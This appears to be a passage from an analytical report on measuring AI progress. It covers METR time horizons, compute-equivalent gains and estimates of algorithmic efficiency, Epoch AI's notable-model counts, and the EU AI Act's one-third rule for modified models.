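Individual tasks also affect the estimates more for models with the longest horizons. About 15% of the suite is public, so the METR note also reports horizons calculated without those tasks. Most changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

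### A scale that stretches

Nguyen and Fithian question whether a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the chart. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve shared by all the models,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log2 t)

where α is the ability of the AI and f converts human time into difficulty. They estimated f from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. It rises almost steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task takes a person ten times as long as a 2-minute one, yet it is hardly more difficult for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

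Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates predict held-out results better than METR's do. METR had already found in its own note that one common slope for all models predicts better than a separate slope for each.

The flat stretch doesn't necessarily make recent progress less impressive. The January scores double every 117 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly within the easy range, and every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, entirely above that range. If each of the later doublings required a larger gain in ability, then ability grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, even though the doubling time barely changed.

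### Real research work

The most ambitious criticism is that the chart exaggerates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. He also claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would predict if extended.

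OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's formula to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives the following rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
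|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The level of the horizon supports Naam. METR had put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours months earlier, more than five times the October figure. The growth rate depends on the success rate chosen. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not far from METR's 131 days, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The odds of success rose by a factor of 3.6 on the longer tasks and 2.9 on the shorter ones, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and limits growth in the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are only suggestive, because they are extrapolations to task lengths far below the shortest in the data. They fit Naam's finding but not METR's results on its own tasks, where the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

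METR has never claimed that the length of a model's time horizon carries over to other work. In its reply to critics, METR notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean one can delegate tasks of that length. The people METR times on its tasks also start each one without background knowledge. On five real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

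In the same study, METR tested whether progress is slower on messier tasks. It rated its tasks on 16 features of real work, such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and each additional feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. But success rates improved at similar speeds on messy and clean tasks. This evidence is limited because no task had more than 8 of the 16 features, while METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

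The November update adds more tasks of this kind. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, the models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the critics of the 2023 study of GPT-4, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work is needed. A suite with more such tasks will probably give today's models shorter horizons than the old one did. METR would then have to rerun earlier models to draw a consistent trend, but developers keep withdrawing those models.

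## New methods: expressing a better technique as extra compute

A better technique can raise scores without a new network, as Johan Land's program did on ARC-AGI-2. Such a technique has no natural place on a chart of models, so researchers who want to count it estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Published estimates of how fast AI methods improve by this measure range from less than a factor of 2 per year to about a factor of 60, mostly because researchers count different models and different kinds of compute.

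### How the conversion works

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as last year, and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute is 12 times as large.

For a single technique, the corresponding number is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it for techniques that developers apply after pre-training. The calculation has four steps:

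1. Train a model with compute C and test it without the technique.
2. Test a model with the same training compute and the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations scores 60% on a test, and a new prompting method raises its score to 70%. If a model without the method would need 5 × 10^24 training operations to reach 70%, the method's gain is 5.

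The result depends on how much extra compute helps. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

score = k · ln(compute) + b

then a technique that raises b by Δb has a gain of e^(Δb/k). When ten times the compute adds 10 points, a technique worth 10 points has a gain of 10. When ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same technique has a gain of 100. A technique can therefore look more powerful simply because compute does little for the test in question.

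### The 2023 survey

Davidson and his co-authors collected published results for five kinds of technique: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. They ran no experiments of their own, and often they could find only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20.

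| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model choose | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | 10% | unchanged |
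| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But a gain of 20 on arithmetic from using a calculator doesn't make a model as useful as one with 20 times the training compute, because extra pre-training usually improves many kinds of task, not just arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure and treat the figures together as a guide to the typical size of the gains.

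### Why gains don't multiply

Two techniques with gains of 5 each usually offer a combined gain of less than 25 (5 × 5), because they often fix some of the same mistakes. For instance, a calculator and a program that checks answers both catch wrong sums. Techniques can also make each other more effective, or help large models more than small ones, as step-by-step reasoning typically does. Davidson and his co-authors therefore measured each gain at the scale of the original experiment and didn't try to combine them.

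Later experiments measured the shortfall for pre-training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared an older network design with a modern one that included several improvements. Multiplying the improvements' separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the modern network's actual gain was 7.9-fold.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, the newer collections brought a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to 44-fold. Used together, they brought a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. In both experiments, the combined gain was only about a third of the product of the separate gains.

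Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But two effects can be nearly additive in test scores without multiplying when converted into compute.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an unusually direct measurement of what post-training adds. It had access to GPT-4's base model and two versions OpenAI had released, so it could hold the base model fixed. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model. The 195 test tasks required a model to act as an agent, for example by repairing a server, building a small website or researching a question.

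In a simple scaffold, the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference that METR reports as 26 points before rounding. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold raised the score by a similar amount. By this measure, OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as a new generation did, although a count of base models would show no change.

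METR then tried to improve the June version by adding tools, changing the prompts, and having the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a second model chose the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each rate had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could also have been around 16 points.

The 26 points may be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and, for some kinds of task, kept only the tasks on which an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success. The experiment still suggests that outsiders can gain a great deal by applying standard training to a raw base model, but may find it hard to add much to a model that is already well trained.

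### Three estimates of yearly progress

It isn't practical to measure the gain from every technique and combine the results, so most estimates of overall progress use the models that developers have released. The earliest well-known estimate, by Hernandez and Brown in 2020, predates large language models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, which meant that effective compute doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such a result depends on the chosen score. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, but might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Better methods therefore seem to matter more when the score is harder, and can seem to explain almost all of the progress.

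For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It avoids choosing one score by fitting a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀))

"Algorithmic progress in language models" treats better methods as making a network behave as if its number of weights, N, and its amount of training text, D, were growing at yearly rates g and h. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so better methods alone multiply effective compute by e^(g+h) each year. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, or falls by a factor of about 3 a year.

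Ho and colleagues obtained a higher figure in December 2025 from the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the three generations of Meta's Llama models they used, scores rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), and this slope is the k in the earlier formula. Record-setting models improved by 0.297 a year beyond what compute alone would explain. That gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

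*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, gives the highest of the three estimates. Scher set thresholds 5 points apart on Artificial Analysis' index. For each threshold, he tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it over time, and fitted a line. The median rate was 16 times a year and a weighted average was 57, which he rounds to 60.

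| | 2024 study | Ho and colleagues | Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | language models from 2012 to 2023 | record-setting models, with k from 12 Llama models | models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a score with the least compute |
| Distilled models | no allowance for their gains | left out | included |
| Effect of post-training | excluded | partly included | included |
| Compute used in post-training | excluded | mostly missing | excluded |
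| What falls in cost | a given loss, on a fitted curve | the latest record, compared with older methods | a score that an earlier model had already reached |
| Efficiency gain per year | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 6 times (1 to 50) | 16 to 60 times |

### Where the spread comes from

Much of the disagreement is about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the training compute. That is a more than 30-fold gain if only the small model's own training is counted, but including the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of the original, which saves no compute. Distillation by itself also doesn't show a frontier developer how to build a model better than the teacher.

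Scher includes distilled models because he wants to know how soon others can catch up with an existing ability, and in practice those others can learn from existing models. That is the right choice for someone worried about how quickly a dangerous ability will spread. Ho and his co-authors exclude distilled models because they want to know what the compute in the final training run achieves on its own, so the two estimates would differ even if both were perfectly accurate.

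The choice of method matters almost as much. Using the same scores, Ho and his co-authors get about 9× a year if they follow the models with the most efficient methods instead of those with the highest scores. An approach like Scher's gives a median of 10× a year in their data, and an ordinary regression gives 20×.

Estimates of progress vary widely even among the Llama models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and progress of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and progress of 20 times a year. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the improvement to compute, which leaves more for methods, and it makes each remaining point worth more compute.

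Scher's average depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45. The slope for that score corresponds to progress of 30,000 times a year, based on models released within seven months. xAI's Grok 3 reached the score first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. As Scher acknowledges, nobody made a tenfold improvement in methods that week. Without this threshold, his weighted average falls from 57 to about 25 times a year, while the median stays at about 16.

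Including models with less certain compute figures, such as Grok 4, has the opposite effect, raising Scher's median from 16 to 70 while hardly changing the average. It is therefore hard to call either summary better in general.

A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered the method unreliable because its results vary so widely, but the critic's own forecast was close to Scher's. Scher expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall by a factor of 20 in the year to September 2026, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic's forecast implied a factor of about 13.

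Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so checking that forecast a year later would require testing new models on the old version.

Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three figures equivalent to halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. One is the 2024 study's figure for training compute, and another comes from a study of the price of using models. Reducing the compute needed for training is different from reducing the price of use, and a developer may accept a longer training run to make its model cheaper to run.

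### One multiplier for every scale

All three estimates rest on the assumption that better methods save the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training two network designs at several sizes. They compared the LSTM, which was common in language models before 2017, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

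The reason is that transformers improve faster as compute grows. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives the new design's gain over an old model trained with compute C:

gain = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If p equals q, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with the training budget.

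This can produce apparent progress without new ideas. Developers' largest training budgets have grown about 4.1 times a year. If a gain grows as C^0.35, it increases by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6, each year, even if every developer keeps using the same method. Gundlach and his co-authors calculate that the gain from modern transformers grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to a slightly simpler transformer, the gain is a constant factor of 2, so the yearly rate is zero.

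They then tried to reconstruct all the progress up to 2023. At 2023 training budgets of around 10^22 operations, they account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and better balancing network size against the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Both help more at larger scale, so the total gain might be only about 20 times for a training run of 10^16 operations.

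If this is right, a company whose budget stops growing would see much slower progress than the usual estimates suggest, and small developers have benefited less from better methods than large ones. Researchers might also reject a good idea because it shows little benefit in a small trial.

#### The case for keeping one number

The 2024 study had tested this possibility in its appendix, using versions of the formula in which the exponents α and β change over time. The estimated changes were very small, and a version with only this kind of progress predicted new data about as poorly as one with no progress. The researchers concluded that the effect was negligible in their data and left it out.

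Gundlach's experiments are more direct evidence about this design change than historical data, which mix better methods with bigger budgets. Small changes in exponents can also have large effects over a wide range of compute. If the exponents p and q are 0.10 and 0.11, the gain grows about 3.5-fold when compute grows a millionfold.

Epoch AI's article accepts that scale matters but objects to relying too much on the experiments. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so applying their results to modern budgets means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Models also improved in the year before the article, even though training compute didn't grow much. Better data explain that more easily than methods that need ever larger budgets.

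The simplification may be harmless for some questions. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the largest ones, uses a single rate of progress and argues that changing the exponent would not change its results. A single rate can also describe the past accurately, provided budgets kept growing as they did in the data. It misleads when a forecaster keeps the rate but assumes budgets stop growing.

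The benefit of better training data may also depend on scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes most of the measured gains to better training text, and Patel and Han's results support this for small models. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a much bigger and messier collection. They trained with at most 10^19 operations, so their estimate of 1.57 times a year probably understates progress at the frontier. It also leaves out synthetic data and improvements whose only effect is to make very large training runs possible.

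### Reasoning training and the cost of an answer

This measure is even harder to apply to reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the model then uses more compute on each question. Epoch AI's article cites an estimate that early reasoning models had a gain of about 10 on science and mathematics tests. The estimate includes the compute saved in training but not the extra compute used to answer questions.

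A simple formula shows how this can inflate the gain. Let G be the technique's real gain in training efficiency, C the training compute and I the compute used per answer:

score = k · ln(G · C) + m · ln(I)

If the technique also multiplies I by r, and a researcher attributes the whole improvement to training, the apparent gain is

G · r^(m/k)

As an invented example, suppose the real gain is threefold and the model uses 10 times as much compute per answer. If the extra compute per answer improves scores as much as tripling the training compute, the apparent gain is ninefold.

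Scher's comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family illustrates the trade between training compute and the cost of use. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. Measured by training compute alone, this is progress of about 40 times a year. But the newer model costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and it writes many more tokens.

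Scher leaves this cost out because a single task usually costs little. He cites an experiment in which models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The price hardly matters to someone assessing whether an attacker could do this at all. His critic replied that costs do matter for the hardest tasks worth automating today, on which a customer may run a model for a long time.

Leaving out the compute used for reasoning training is a separate problem. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in his data, though Grok 4 used far more. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, an estimate that counts only pre-training makes the model look twice as efficient as it is. Few developers publish the figures needed to correct the estimate.

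The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check on the tenfold figure. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.9 points above GPT-4o. Judging by the Llama models, ten times the compute is worth about 9 points on this scale, so o1's gain is equivalent to using about 32 times the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead uses about 15 points, based on a wider set of models, which lowers the multiple to about 8.5. Neither figure isolates the effect of reasoning training, because o1 used more compute per answer and may differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

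The benefit of reasoning training probably also depends on scale. Epoch AI's article suggests that such training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Millidge's explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise there are no good outputs to reward. The gain of 10 for o1 is therefore a poor guide to what the same training would have done for a much weaker model.

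### What depends on the estimate

In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess was progress of about 10 times a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In September 2026, Cunningham and his co-authors listed that figure alongside estimates of 3 and 3.5 times, and 1.5 to 2.5 times for pre-training at different scales. They used 3 in their main calculation of whether AI's help with AI research could accelerate progress without growth in staff or compute.

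In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(ln of yearly efficiency growth / ln of yearly research growth) × 6.5 × u > 1

Here 6.5 is the number of index points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1 and u has to exceed 0.15. They estimate u at roughly 0.09, based on Anthropic staff who reported that Claude made them four times as productive, spread over a 16-point rise in the index. They therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

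With Ho's figure of 10 times a year instead of 3, the first term becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the required u falls to 0.07, below the current estimate of 0.09. This is weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the reported fourfold productivity is very likely too high and research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. With 2.5 times a year, the top of the range for pre-training, the required u would be 0.18, twice the current estimate.

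## Counting models in a database: Epoch AI's notable models

Many researchers who estimate how fast AI methods improve take their list of models from Epoch AI's database. By November 2026, Epoch had marked 1,128 of its 3,731 models as notable. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, uses the notable models to compare countries. One edition counted 61 notable models for 2024, and the next counted 98 for the same year.

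### Which models get a row

Epoch AI lists a model only if it is reliably documented, includes some form of learning, and has actually been trained. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine with no paper of its own, but excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of machine because nobody trained a model for it.

A model in the database is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

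- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark.
- It was historically significant.
- Epoch's staff consider it just as notable for another reason.

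The words "whichever is greater" make the cost test much stricter than the $1 million figure suggests, because that figure stopped applying once any model cost more than $100 million. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's analysis of Epoch's data, reports that the most expensive model in the March 2026 files cost about $388 million, and one percent of that is about $3.9 million.

Two other labels depend only on training compute. A large-scale model was trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations. A frontier model was in the top 10 by training compute at its release, according to the overview in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), or in the top 5, according to Epoch AI's download page in November 2026.

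The labels overlap less than you might expect from their names. Malik matched the files by model name and found that only 157 of the 491 large-scale models were also notable. Only 37 of the 137 frontier models were large-scale, because an old model could be ahead of other models of its time with far less than 10^23 operations.

Both compute labels also rely on estimates. Epoch AI considers its "confident" figures accurate within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. GPT-5's estimated range spans a factor of 10, so its rank among competing models is uncertain.

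### One family, five candidates

Epoch's documentation says that, for a family of models, the database "preferentially includes the version that used the most compute". Other versions can have their own rows if they are notable themselves. The older *Epoch Database Guide* says that smaller members should be left out of statistics because one design would otherwise count too heavily.

Suppose a developer releases a model in three sizes and later trains the largest one further. Another company then fine-tunes the updated model. The costs below use Epoch's figures for Llama 2-70B, which cost $1.1 million to train and used about 8 × 10^23 operations.

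| Model | Total training compute | Approximate cost | Passes the cost test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 × 10^24 | $1.4 million | no |
| Medium | 6 × 10^24 | $8 million | yes |
| Large, at launch | 3 × 10^25 | $41 million | yes |
| Large, updated | 3.1 × 10^25 | $43 million | yes |
| Fine-tune of the update | slightly over 3.1 × 10^25 | $14,000 for the fine-tuning | depends on whose costs count |

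If Epoch keeps only the version with the most compute, this family gets one row. Under a literal reading, that row would be the other company's fine-tune, because Epoch counts both pre-training and fine-tuning compute, so a fine-tune always has a higher total than its base model. Epoch almost certainly doesn't intend this. The next candidate is the updated large model, but choosing it would date the whole family to the update rather than the launch.

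If Epoch also keeps every version that is notable in its own right, three models in the family are notable by the cost test alone, or four if the base model's cost counts toward the fine-tune's. All five are large-scale. With a flat $1 million threshold, the small model would have been notable too.

The rule therefore leaves a lot to the staff's judgment. That is reasonable for a curated database, but it means two careful people could count the same release differently.

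### Moving the bar

The *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion. By October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed high training cost among the reasons for including a model. The June 2026 documentation has the 5,000-citation threshold and the 1% clause. It is unclear when the citation threshold changed, because Epoch's changelog doesn't mention the change in entries up to May 2026, and its main data page still gave the old figure in July 2026.

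Both changes favour recent models. Older models often qualified through citations, so a higher bar removes some of them, while few models cost millions of dollars to train before about 2020. The changes also favour companies over universities, which can rarely spend that much on one model and often wait years for citations. Even under the looser bar, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found no notable academic models for 2024 and warned readers not to conclude that universities had produced none. (HAI is Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.)

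Epoch doesn't say whether it reclassified old entries, but two editions of the AI Index provide a test. The 2025 edition used Epoch's data from 17 March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used data from 12 February 2026. Their totals for the same years differ:

| Year of release | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 49 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
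| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |

The total fell for every year from 2016 to 2020, by 26 models altogether. Adding forgotten models can only raise a past year's total, so Epoch must have taken at least 26 models off the notable list for those years or changed their dates. The most likely explanation is that it applied the higher citation bar to old entries.

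Comparisons between distant years change the most. The number of notable models per year grew by 20% from 2018 to 2024 according to the 2025 edition, and by 165% according to the 2026 edition.

### Comparing countries

The 2025 edition of the AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from France. For 2025, the next edition counted 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The Next Web (2026) compared the two editions and reported that China's count had doubled.

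The 2026 edition contradicts this, reporting that releases fell in all major regions between 2024 and 2025. If so, its data for 2024 must have included at least 31 Chinese models, more than twice the 15 in the previous edition, and at least 51 American ones. Fudan University made the same kind of comparison with earlier editions and reported 15 Chinese models for both 2023 and 2024, although the 2025 edition says China's number fell.

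The count for the latest year in each edition is always incomplete because Epoch tries to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months. The 2025 edition reported a 42% drop in notable models from 2023 to 2024 and suggested that larger training runs and more complex technology might be responsible. The 2026 edition reported a drop of 18% between the same two years, less than half as large.

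The 2026 edition reports a 3% fall in 2025, from 98 models to 95, but this could easily turn into a rise. The edition's web summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), already gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, possibly from newer data. The ratio between the two countries is about 1.7 in both versions, so a ratio taken from one copy of the data is safer to quote than a change between editions.

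Even within one copy of the database, the comparison between countries depends on whether one counts models or developers. OpenAI produced 19 of the notable models in 2025, more than any other developer. But the United States (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and the University of Illinois) and China (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax) each had seven developers with at least two notable models that year. LG AI Research produced four of South Korea's five models.

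The treatment of sizes and updates matters too. The public model pages of Epoch AI, which are separate from the notable list, include five dated versions of GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They also include six versions of DeepSeek-V3 and seven general-purpose Qwen3 models with open weights, two of which are updates of the largest of the seven. Counting only these models gives:

| What counts as a model | United States | China |
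|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 8 | 13 |
| Every version of the largest size | 6 | 9 |
| Each size once, without updates | 4 | 6 |
| Each family once | 2 | 2 |

Four model families can't show which country is ahead, but they show how a country could gain entries in the database without training more families. China gains more from counting every entry in this example, while OpenAI's frequent releases raise the United States' count in the 2025 notable list.

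The AI Index counts a model developed in two countries once for each, so adding up the country totals counts it twice. Malik found 199 rows with the country "United States of America,United States of America", apparently because two American organisations had worked together. A program that treats this value as a separate country will undercount American models.

### Counting models above a compute threshold

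A fixed compute threshold avoids judgments about importance. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which introduced Epoch's large-scale list, reported 81 models above 10^23 operations and another 86 that might be. By November 2026, the database had 521 models that were or might be above the threshold, about three times as many.

Such growth is largely automatic when budgets rise. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate in the previous section, the leading developer's compute increases tenfold in

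ln(10) / ln(4.1) ≈ 1.6 years

A model that would once have broken the record for compute soon becomes ordinary, and more developers can afford to train one like it.

Epoch has also projected how many notable models will pass thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations by 2030. According to a copy of the report on Longterm Wiki, once a threshold falls far behind the largest models, fewer of the models above it will be notable or publicly documented. The projections will then undercount the models above that threshold.

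By Malik's figures, about two thirds of the known large-scale models at 10^23 operations were already missing from the notable list. A regulator estimating how many models a legal threshold will cover should therefore treat a projection of notable models as a minimum.

### Two million rows on Hugging Face

Epoch's staff choose which models to include in their database, but anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied about 2 million models there, more than 500 for every model in Epoch's database. They arranged the models in family trees, which connect a modified model to the one its developer started from. The parent of a fine-tune may also be a fine-tune, so a tree can have several generations.

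Family trees help because so much of the site consists of modified copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measured downloads by how developers had derived each model. At the first step of modification, fine-tuning on example answers accounted for 21% of downloads, continued pre-training for 16% and quantization for 4%. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, so it adds an entry to the site without adding to what the model can do.

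The site also omits many of the strongest models because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models. Of the 95 notable models in the AI Index for 2025, 45 were available through an API, where customers can use a model but not download it. The number of uploads could double in a year when no model set a record, or stay flat while closed models improved rapidly.

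Epoch's total doesn't measure capability either, since every notable model adds one to the count, whether it greatly improves on earlier models or barely differs from them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and DeepSeek-V3.2 have separate rows in the data behind Epoch AI's capability index, with scores of 144.7 and 144.6. Rahman and his co-authors' list of large-scale models included both AlphaGo, which plays a board game, and Gemini, a general-purpose model. In its article on the 2026 AI Index, The Next Web put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at less than 3 percentage points, although the United States had two thirds more notable models.

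Epoch's database is better for studying who develops influential models and what resources they use. For example, companies alone produced 92% of the notable models in 2025, whereas universities had led until 2014. The changing rules may exaggerate that shift somewhat, but it is far too large for them to have caused it. Hugging Face is more useful for studying what people do with open models after release, including which ones they adapt and how widely the models derived from a base model spread.

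## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

A regulator has to decide who is responsible for a modified model, even when it is unclear whether the model counts as new. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of each general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. A second company that trains the model further and sells the result may become a provider too. The European Commission's main test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

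Providers must document their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations of earlier sections) is in this category. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

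If every modification created a new provider, these duties would reach many small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. But if modifying a model never created a new provider, a company could transform a model without anyone having to document or test the result. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce new models, but the text doesn't specify when it does.

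### One rule for the developer, another for everyone else

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's original developer differently from others who modify it later. For the original developer, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later changes the developer makes are part of the same model, so the Commission in effect counts base models. By this rule, Olmo 3.1 Think is the same model as its predecessor, and Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5.

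Distillation is harder to classify because the Commission doesn't say whether a small network that learns from a larger one shares the larger one's lifecycle or starts its own. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, and responds by interpreting the word "model" broadly.

The broad reading also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this extension covers a model's whole lifecycle. A version released in 2026 can therefore have the later deadline if its developer built it on a base model that was already on the market in July 2025, but not if it came from a new pre-training run.

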